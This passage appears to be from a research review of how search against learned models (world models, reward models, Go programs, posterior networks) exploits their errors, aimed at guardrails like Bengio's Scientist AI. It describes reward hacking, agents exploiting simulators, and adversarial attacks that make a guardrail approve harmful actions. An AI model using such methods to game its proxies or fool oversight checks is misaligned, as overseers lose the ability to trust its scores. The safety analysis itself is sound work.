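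A wrong prior also brings back the curse, even if Q equals P_n exactly. The immunity result is an average over worlds drawn from the prior, so it may not hold in the one world the user is in. Suppose the three options in the normal example all have a true value of 0, but the user's prior gives their values a standard deviation of 1. The user halves the estimates as before and, on average, expects 0.42 from the option that looks best, but gets 0.

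A deliberately vague prior can be worse. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) discusses an example of Dawid's in which a researcher takes one measurement with a standard error of 1 and draws a conclusion only if it is positive. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 shrinks the measurement by just 1%, so nearly all the selection bias remains. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) faced this problem at Meta, where analysts use the same online experiments to pick the best treatments and measure their effects. They warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably even more sensitive than usual to the prior when analysts have selected the winners, and they adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment.

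The prior also has to be right about how the data reached the system. If journals publish only the successful trials of a drug, and none of the theories include this possibility, P_n will overrate the drug. Demski objects more broadly that Bayesian guarantees usually need at least one of the theories to be true, whereas the world is more complicated than any theory a system inside it can write down.

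The remaining exception is an asker who has information that the Predictor lacks. Suppose a guardrail has data on a hundred bridges, and P_n gives each a 0.1% chance of collapsing under a heavy convoy. An engineer knows from an unrecorded inspection that one of them is cracked. If he wants a collapse, he will propose sending the convoy over that bridge, and the guardrail will approve it. The 0.1% was correct given the data, but the engineer's choice also depended on the inspection, so the equation E[μ_c | D] = m_c no longer holds. An engineer who wanted to prevent a collapse would avoid the cracked bridge, and his convoys would be safer than predicted.

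In principle, the developers could include the proposal in the query's context. An exact posterior would then treat the engineer's choice of bridge as evidence, so its answer would depend on what he is likely to know and want. This protects people only to the extent that the system's theories describe the engineer well.

### The winner's curse and Goodhart's law

The winner's curse is an older idea from auctions. Several companies bid for a construction contract, each with its own estimate of the cost, and the lowest bidder wins. That bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. The mathematics is similar, but in an auction several bidders estimate the same quantity, and each sees only its own estimate. A sensible bidder must allow for the fact that, if it wins, its rivals probably made higher estimates. The planner has no rivals and sees all the estimates.

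Statisticians also use "winner's curse" for the overestimate in experiments like Meta's. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it from regret and shows that the best correction depends on which of them the decision maker wants to reduce.

Goodhart's law is broader than the optimizer's curse. In its popular form, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs because the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Demski, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably a good player, but less exceptional at basketball than in height. This is essentially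 the optimizer's curse, and *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayes' rule can correct for it. Demski withdrew that claim a few months later because it assumes the prior is correct.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal changes at the extremes. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk, so he would have been a poor choice for the team. A directed search can cause the same problem for the Predictor by reaching queries so unlike the training queries that its accuracy on ordinary queries doesn't predict its accuracy on these. The n-fold limit still applies to a user who takes the best of a few draws from π, even if some are strange.

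Causal Goodhart can occur even if every answer is exact. A wet driveway is good evidence of wet grass, since rain wets both, but hosing down the driveway won't water the lawn. A planner trying to get the grass wet should ask what would happen if someone wet the driveway. If it asks instead how likely wet grass is given a wet driveway, it will get a high probability that is correct but doesn't answer that question. A learned model can acquire a similar error during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), give the example of a reward model that scores long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

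Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who manipulates the measure for their own ends. The engineer with the cracked bridge is a simple case, and he succeeds against an exact posterior. Against Q, he could also search for phrasings that the Predictor gets wrong.

### Why the largest errors matter most

The damage from selection depends heavily on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Normal errors have light tails, but errors are heavy-tailed if, for example, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x³.

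Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true values follow a standard normal distribution. If the errors also follow a standard normal distribution, an option with a score of 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one with a score of 100 has an expected true value of 50. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the expected true value is only about 0.4 at a score of 10 and about 0.04 at a score of 100. A true value of 10 is so rare that a high score is much more likely to come from a huge error.

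Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results for a user who accepts only options that score above some threshold, assuming the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average over all options, so the search ends up no better than a random choice. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

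El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rough guide to how selective a user can safely be, based on the correlation between the measure and the goal over all options. With a correlation of 0.99 and heavy-tailed errors, they warn against selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, or about the best of seven. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula puts the limit near the best of 50 billion. Two measures can therefore look equally good on ordinary options but become unsafe at very different levels of selection.

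All of this assumes that errors are independent of true values, which is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors have light tails and average to zero at every true value. The true values are standard normal. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. As the threshold rises, nearly all the options that pass it are mediocre with large errors, and their average true value stays below 1. Something similar could happen to a planner if the Predictor is very accurate about excellent, well-studied actions and erratic about mediocre ones.

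Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors more systematically. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the measure keeps improving the goal, whatever the correlation between the two. In their other case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting harder then drives the expected goal towards zero, its lowest possible value, and so eventually does worse than choosing at random. The decline in this example is faster when the tail is lighter, so tail weight alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

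The Predictor's answers are probabilities, so its errors can't exceed 1 and can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but they can still be concentrated in a few huge mistakes. For example, two Predictors could each have a root-mean-square error of 0.001. One has small, normally distributed errors on every query. The other is perfect except on one query in a million, where it predicts certain success for an action that is certain to fail. A planner draws a million actions from π, which would all look equally good without the errors, and takes the one with the highest answer. With the first Predictor, the planner overestimates the chance of success by about 0.005. With the second, about 63% of the time, it picks an action that is certain to fail. Yet the second Predictor's average error is 10^(−6), about 800 times lower than the first's.

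## What happens when a planner or designer searches against a learned model

Researchers can measure this overestimation when they can check a selected option's true value. The clearest measurements come from video games and language models, where a computer can check this easily. The searches in these experiments are meant to find good outcomes, and wrong answers don't help them do that. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior in any of these experiments, so the measured gap is the whole difference between prediction and outcome. But an exact posterior with the right prior would show no gap on average, so a large, consistent gap must come from approximation or bad assumptions.

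### Agents that practise inside a learned game

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a high reward. When real trials are slow or dangerous, developers can let the agent practise inside a world model, a network that has learned to predict the result of each action. The agent may then earn its reward by exploiting the network's mistakes, which won't help it in reality. *RENEW* (2026) describes this "model exploitation" as the central vulnerability of the approach.

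Ha and Schmidhuber measured this in *World Models* (2018) by training an agent for one level of the shooting game Doom without letting it practise in the game itself. The player has to dodge fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived, up to about 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player dies. The second network was then used as the simulator. A search program tested 64 small controllers at a time, each over 16 simulated games, and used the results to generate the next 64.

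The simulator has a temperature setting that controls how random its predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had nothing to dodge and nearly always survived to the end of the simulated game. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random moves, which score 210. In other early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber had given the controller access to the simulator's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

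At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the agent scored lower in it. Someone who saw only the simulated scores would have had no reason to choose 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only by testing the agents in the real game.

The temperature changes the simulator, not the amount of search. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tracked what happens as the search continues, using a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. Kieto trained a small network to simulate all 206 units on the map, trained an agent in simulated episodes of 1,400 time steps, and had it play 60 real games from each side after every update.

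In two runs, the agent repeatedly rose to about 30 wins out of 60 on its better side, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the collapse in the slower run, real wins had a correlation of only 0.23 with reward in the simulator, but 0.84 with kills in real games. The agent was learning to stop fighting, because the simulator rewarded safe play too much and the training reward penalized deaths. None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulator revealed the problem.

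The original simulator predicted about the right number of tower falls on the recordings it had learned from, but 1.79 times as many as occurred in the final agent's games. Some of this is ordinary distribution shift, since the agent had done much of its training in later versions of the simulator and so hadn't specifically sought out the original's mistakes. Kieto produced those later versions by continually retraining the simulator on the agent's newest real games, which reduced the ratio to 1.16.

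Kieto tested the repair by taking an agent that won 53% of its real games and training it for 40 more updates in each simulator. Its win rate fell to 49% after training in the original simulator and rose to 58% after training in the repaired one. In the full system, Kieto also removed the penalty for deaths and penalized the agent for straying from its best earlier version. That agent won 70% of its games from one side of the map and none from the other, but the opponent's program also won none from that side when playing against itself.

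Even in the repaired simulator, heroes die too rarely, by a factor of 2.4. As a result, the agent takes too many risks in real games and loses 3.3 heroes for each one it kills.

Feeding new experience back into the model is also useful in robotics. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations the robot reaches only after it has changed. But the method requires acting in the real world and seeing the result. Kieto's loop used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the agent, and a planner deciding whether to release a new organism can't run that many trials.

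### More accurate simulators

Agents can learn much more from better simulators. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a two-billion-parameter network to simulate Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. A person playing inside the simulator could complete 14 out of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator they tested. They then trained an agent, called Dreamer 4, inside the simulator without any practice in the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of real games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent they built from Google's Gemma 3, trained only to imitate the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

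Besides relying on the simulator's accuracy, Hafner and colleagues trained the simulator on ordinary stretches of play, because training it on a selection of successes could have made it too optimistic. They also penalized the agent for moving far from the behaviour in the recordings. The success rates show that the agent learned skills that work in the real game, but the simulator may still have overestimated how well the agent would do.

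*Dream-MPC* (2026) directly compares predicted and actual rewards on a task where a controller swings up a two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences over 30 test episodes. This is probably because the controller plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so it can correct a bad prediction before acting on many more. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and replanning can't undo an irreversible action.

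*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also gives a theoretical limit on how safe an imperfect model can be. It counts a model as exploitable if the model rates one policy above another that is really better. If policies may change their behaviour over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or, trivially, all policies have the same value.

The theorem doesn't show that a search will find a serious mistake. A model counts as exploitable even if it only reverses the ranking of two policies whose true values differ by a millionth, which is too small a difference to matter. The paper therefore also gives a looser definition that tolerates small reversals, and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without risking larger ones.

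### Designs that score too well

A biologist can train a model on measured proteins and then search for a new protein with a high predicted value. Suppose the model was trained on proteins with one or two changes and correctly learned that each of ten changes makes the protein brighter. It may then predict that a protein with all ten is the brightest, even if the ten together stop it from folding. The model could still be very accurate on all the proteins anyone had measured.

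In *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), Fannjiang and colleagues named the underlying problem feedback covariate shift. The pharmacist's move to a children's hospital was an ordinary covariate shift. In feedback covariate shift, the new distribution also depends on the trained model, as it does whenever a user chooses inputs based on the model's predictions. Fannjiang and colleagues construct confidence sets that remain valid under this dependence.

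Searching a learned model doesn't always produce bad designs. *Design-Bench* (2022) compares methods for improving designs using only existing data, across tasks from many domains. Simple methods did comparatively well, including naive gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design in whatever direction raises its predicted value. But a design can be better than anything in the data and still fall far short of its predicted value. That shortfall may not matter to designers who only want an improvement, but it matters when a guardrail compares a predicted probability of harm with a threshold, because the prediction itself must then be accurate.

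Prompts for language models are also designs, and searching over them can go wrong in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Wahi in which an automated change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the expected wording but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

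### How the gap grows with optimization

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this goes wrong. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing.

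They optimized against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user takes the one with the highest proxy score, much as the planner picks from n actions. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio between the optimized and original distributions of answers, taken over the optimized answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

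Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy, and R is zero before any optimization. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The best-of-n formula also gives an estimate of how far the gold score will fall short of the proxy score. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Suppose the proxy score rises linearly at the gold score's initial rate, so that it equals αd. At the peak, the proxy score is then α²/(2β), twice the gold score. Even a user who stops there gets only half the improvement predicted by the proxy score, and the gap between the scores, βd², keeps growing in proportion to the KL divergence. This is an approximation, because real proxy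 scores rose only roughly linearly.

Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because with such errors the true score would keep rising with selection. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its scores no longer reflect quality. They don't think their language models were capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are.

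As the proxies grew larger, the coefficient β fell smoothly, so the gold score declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Making the optimized language model larger had surprisingly little effect. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

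The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences.

### What newer and larger models change

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the basic experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to pick the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

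This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the fit doesn't identify the exact formula. For the two larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M.

Aouad and colleagues also derived the slow growth from a simple model in which the true scores of the answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. For any way of using the comparisons, the average gain is at most

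σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M limits the user because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the user can't do better than finding the best relevant answer among those 2M. The largest of many normal values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so to double this limit, the developers would need to raise the amount of data to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

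The formula suggests that users can safely search harder, but only a little, as their reward model learns from more data. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A user without gold scores sees only the proxy score and can't tell from it that the peak has passed.

Newer kinds of reward have the same problem. Some developers now grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and was lower by step 600. The proxy score kept climbing to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that judges with better reasoning aren't necessarily more reliable under optimization, so a more capable judge may not solve the problem.

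But imperfect scores need not cause a decline, because the damage depends on how the errors are distributed across answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks all the answers correctly, so the user picks the best one.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that are wrong about different answers. Suppose an answer's true score is its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1. One proxy is exact except that it reverses the order of the top tenth, so an answer at 0.9 gets a score of 1 and the best answer gets 0.9. Another proxy reverses the bottom tenth instead. Both have an average error of 0.005. With the second proxy, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is almost certainly the best one. With the first, a user who searches long enough will choose an answer with a true score near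 0.9 and a predicted score near 1, an error about 20 times the average.

In the paper's comparison, proxies with errors among the best answers looked acceptable under light optimization, but their performance collapsed under heavy optimization. Average accuracy can't distinguish these proxies from ones with errors elsewhere, and a small test with light selection may not either.

### False treasures and Bayesian averaging

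In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues warn about "false treasures" that exist only in a world model. They have in mind a model trained by maximum likelihood, which favours whichever theory makes the observed data most probable. Even rare errors in such a model can grow when someone optimizes a policy against it. As a remedy, they propose averaging over all plausible theories.

For example, suppose two theories fit the existing evidence equally well. One implies that a new drug cures every patient, and the other that it cures none. An established drug cures 60%. A model that settles on the first theory will recommend the new drug. A Bayesian average over both theories gives the new drug a 50% chance of curing a patient, so the established drug looks better. Exact averaging protects the planner from this kind of error however many drugs the planner compares.

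The Scientist AI, however, has to approximate the average over theories with neural networks. Suppose the planner compares 10,000 new drugs, each with an equally plausible favourable and unfavourable theory, and the network misses the unfavourable theory for ten of them. The network averages correctly for the other 9,990, so its average error is only 0.0005. But it predicts that those ten drugs cure everyone, so the planner chooses one of them over the established drug.

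A network could also find both theories but give them the wrong weights. Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine may have to estimate how probable each theory makes the data. They point out that it will tend to underestimate this probability for theories whose consequences are hard to compute, so those theories will lose weight. They see a practical advantage in this, because for large molecules the system would rely on workable approximations from chemistry instead of quantum equations it can't solve. But a theory that is hard to compute could also be the one that correctly predicts a danger.

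Developers could instead sample many theories when a question arrives and average their predictions directly. Suppose each theory says that an action will either succeed or fail, and the exact probability of success is 50% for all 10,000 of a planner's actions. With 100 sampled theories per action, the standard error is five percentage points. If the sampling errors are independent between actions, the action with the highest estimate will appear to have a success rate of about 69%. Using 10,000 theories per action reduces this to about 52% but takes a hundred times as much computation. The extra computation helps only if the sampled theories come from the right posterior.

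Experiments with approximate averaging have had mixed results. Ha and Schmidhuber noted in 2018 that Bayesian models reduce exploitation without solving it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested approximate averaging on simulated robots. They trained 100 networks on the same recordings and treated them as samples from a posterior over world models. Their agent learned to do well on average across the networks, with no penalty for actions whose results were uncertain.

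It averaged 80.1 on 12 movement tasks, close to the 83.6 of the best method that does penalize uncertainty. Its average fell to 71.6 with 20 networks and 65.9 with five, so a better approximation of the posterior helped.

But averaging alone didn't prevent overestimation. Ni and colleagues also ended each simulated run when the networks disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recordings. A stricter limit ended runs much sooner, but the average score dropped to 22.5 and the agent's estimates of its future reward rose far above what it earned.

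This happened because another network estimates the total reward that would come after a run ends, and the agent can exploit that network's errors too. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step, this estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Longer runs therefore reduce the effect of errors in this estimate but give errors in the world model more time to build up.

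A small penalty for disagreement between the networks made little difference on average, but on one task a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. These results don't apply directly to the plan of Bengio and colleagues, which is to average over causal theories instead of whole networks. Disagreement can only reveal errors that the sampled models don't share, and models trained on the same data may all fail to predict the same danger.

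## What happens when an adversary searches against a learned model

The best-documented deliberate search for a model's errors comes from Go, where researchers can play thousands of test games and check predictions against the final score.

### How a weak Go player beats a superhuman one

KataGo learns by playing against itself, like the Go program to which Bengio and colleagues compare the Scientist AI. It was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its network takes a board position and returns the probability of winning and a probability for each possible next move. KataGo uses these numbers to look ahead, and each position it examines before a move is called a "visit". It can compete with top professionals without looking ahead, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

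In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could try out any position on a copy of KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. It played against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones, so it could specialize in their mistakes, unlike in normal self-play, where a program's opponent improves along with it.

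The first adversary used 0.13% as much computation in training as KataGo did, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second search, run against the repaired program, produced an adversary that won all 1,048 games against KataGo without tree search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It otherwise plays badly, and human amateurs beat it.

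In games that KataGo loses to the adversary, its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. Often, this estimate drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. These estimates are the kind of confident falsehoods that worry Bengio and colleagues, and they come from a network whose judgment in ordinary games is superhuman.

More search helps KataGo defend itself, but slowly. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo when it searched 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Bengio and colleagues also plan to spend extra computation at run time on uncertain answers. In KataGo's case, the network that is confidently wrong also guides the extra search, which probably limits how much the search helps.

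An attacker may not need a copy of the model. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running online, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The adversary itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

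### Three attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained these rings. By May 2023, KataGo with only 32 visits won all 50 test games against the old adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about 50% longer, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much of this special training, and two further defences. One was a nine-round arms race in which they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which they used to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, a design that combines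 information from small patches of the board.

| Defence | Old adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% with 4,096 visits |
| Training on hand-picked ring positions | 0% | up to 92%; 56% with 65,536 visits |
| Nine-round arms race | a few percent | up to 90%; 42% with 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% with 512 visits | 78% with 65,536 visits |

The visits in the table are the defending program's. Each defence worked well against the old adversary but failed once Tseng and colleagues trained a new one. Most of the new adversaries still captured rings, but with a slightly different shape or different stones inside. A human who understands the trick can handle all these variations about equally well. One adversary used a different attack, which involved getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against KataGo with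 512 visits.

The defences increased the computation needed for an attack. The adversary that beat the arms-race version used 26% as much computation as that version's training, compared with 14% for the original attack on KataGo. Another adversary used less than 5% and won 81% of games when the defender had 512 visits, but only 4% when it had 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also describe a hybrid of the two network designs that was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still failed on some ring positions.

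KataGo learns to predict who will win its games against itself, whereas the Scientist AI's Predictor has a fixed target, P_n, that doesn't depend on its own mistakes. If both sides in a KataGo game misjudge a threatened ring as safe, the recorded result is misleading. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to KataGo's errors, because a program that plays only a copy of itself may get stuck with a bad way of judging rings. But KataGo still failed on new kinds of rings after training on many examples of old ones, so self-play can't be the whole explanation.

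### Networks that return Bayesian posteriors

Scientists already train networks to do a small version of the Predictor's job. Suppose a neuroscientist has a simulator that turns seven properties of a nerve cell into a voltage recording. She wants to go the other way and find out which properties are plausible given a recording. In neural posterior estimation, she draws the properties from a prior, simulates a recording, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. She then trains a network q that takes a recording x and returns a distribution over the properties θ. The loss is the average of −log q(θ | x), which equals

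E[−log q(θ | x)] = constant + E[KL(p(θ | x) || q(θ | x))]

Here p(θ | x) is the exact posterior, and the KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions match. A flexible enough network therefore reaches the minimum only by returning the exact posterior for every recording that the simulator can produce. The uniqueness argument for the Scientist AI starts from the same property. The average is over simulated recordings, so the simulator determines π.

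Trained networks fall short of this minimum even when nobody is attacking them. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) compared several neural methods and an older method that uses no networks, and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors. It measured expected coverage, which is how often the true parameters fall inside the region where the posterior places, say, 90% of its probability. If they fall inside that region only 70% of the time, the posteriors are overconfident. Averaging several networks made the posteriors more reliable.

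*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which builds on that work, argues that underconfidence is much less harmful than overconfidence, because scientists use posteriors to rule out hypotheses. It also treats perfect approximation as unattainable and recommends that researchers focus on avoiding overconfidence. Good coverage is only a modest achievement, though, because a network that ignores the recording and always returns the prior has perfect expected coverage. A network can also have perfect expected coverage if its overconfidence on some recordings cancels out its underconfidence on others.

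Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, then searched for the observations that mislead such networks the most. For each of six simulators, they took 10,000 new observations and looked for the small change to each one that would move the network's posterior the furthest. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in the observation, and used sizes from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data.

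| Simulator | Unknown parameters | Observation | Length of largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with normal noise | 10 | 10 numbers | 2.13 |
| Predators and prey | 4 | Both populations at 50 times | 0.39 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | Image of 28 × 28 pixels | 0.5 |
| Nerve cell | 7 | Voltage at 200 times | 36.5 |
| Epidemic | 2 | Infections at 50 times | 0.6 |
| Epidemic on a map | 2 | Grid of 30 × 30 cells | 0.45 |

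On every task except the linear one, the worst change moved the posterior several orders of magnitude further, in KL divergence, than a random change of the same size. With larger changes, the networks became overconfident about the wrong parameters. In one case, a barely visible change to a nerve-cell recording with one voltage spike produced a posterior whose simulated recordings had two.

A change in the data should change the posterior somewhat, so a large shift isn't always an error. In the linear model, one can calculate how far the exact posterior can move. With 100,000 training simulations, the attacks moved most networks' posteriors about that far, so those networks were behaving nearly correctly. With only 1,000, the attacks could move the posteriors much further. On some other tasks, Gloeckler and colleagues compared the networks' posteriors with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo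 and confirmed that the networks' estimates for the altered observations were poor.

An observation can look ordinary and still be extremely rare, as the digits show. The simulator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of 784 pixels, so the noise has a typical length of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. The largest attack has a length of 0.5, about a third as much. But the noise is spread over 784 independent directions, while the attack puts its whole length into one. Noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to go that far in a given direction, which would happen less than once in 10^23 images. The simulated training images will therefore almost never include anything like this attack, even though the digit itself may be common.

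This fits two other findings by Gloeckler and colleagues. Some of the most vulnerable observations came from parameters that were common in training. Different types of network were also vulnerable to different changes, so the attacks exploited the particular network at least as much as any peculiarity of the simulator.

The problem also appeared in a realistic model of three nerve cells that control part of a crab's digestive system. The model has 31 parameters, and Gloeckler and colleagues trained the network on 750,000 simulations they selected from eight million as biologically plausible. The network's posteriors reproduced the original recordings closely but not the altered ones.

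### A defence that changes the target

Gloeckler and colleagues tried to make the networks' answers change more smoothly. For a small change δ to the observation,

KL(q(θ | x) || q(θ | x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀ I(x) δ

I(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the network's answer responds to changes in each direction. Adding the sum of its diagonal entries to the training loss as a penalty made the attacks much less effective, and the posteriors tended to be too wide instead of confidently wrong. In the crab model, the posteriors from altered recordings matched the data again. Training took about four times as long with the penalty, compared with about 13 times as long when training directly on attacked observations.

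Over a range of penalty strengths, accuracy on unaltered observations barely changed while robustness varied widely. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same average loss but differ greatly in how much error an adversary's search can cause.

The penalty also prevents the network from converging to the exact posterior, even with unlimited simulations. As the penalty grows, the network's output depends less on the observation, until it matches the prior. If the developers of the Scientist AI used this defence, the network's target would no longer be P_n, and they would need a new argument that its answers are honest.

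Gloeckler and colleagues also tested two simpler methods, training on observations with extra random noise and averaging ten separately trained networks. Neither helped much. Averaging had reduced ordinary overconfidence in Hermans and colleagues' study, so a method that improves typical answers may do little against an adversary's search.

Bayesian neural networks use a more thorough kind of averaging, over many settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability, and have had mixed results. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that this averaging gave image classifiers and similar networks some extra protection, but its theoretical guarantee covers only infinitely large networks. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues found such networks highly vulnerable to relatively simple attacks, even when they used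 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow and unusually accurate way of sampling from the posterior. They also identified errors in earlier studies that had reported robustness.

Feng and colleagues also tried to detect attacks using the networks' own uncertainty, but this was not robust either. The plan to have the Scientist AI refuse queries on which its error estimate is large may have the same weakness.

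### Theories that training misses

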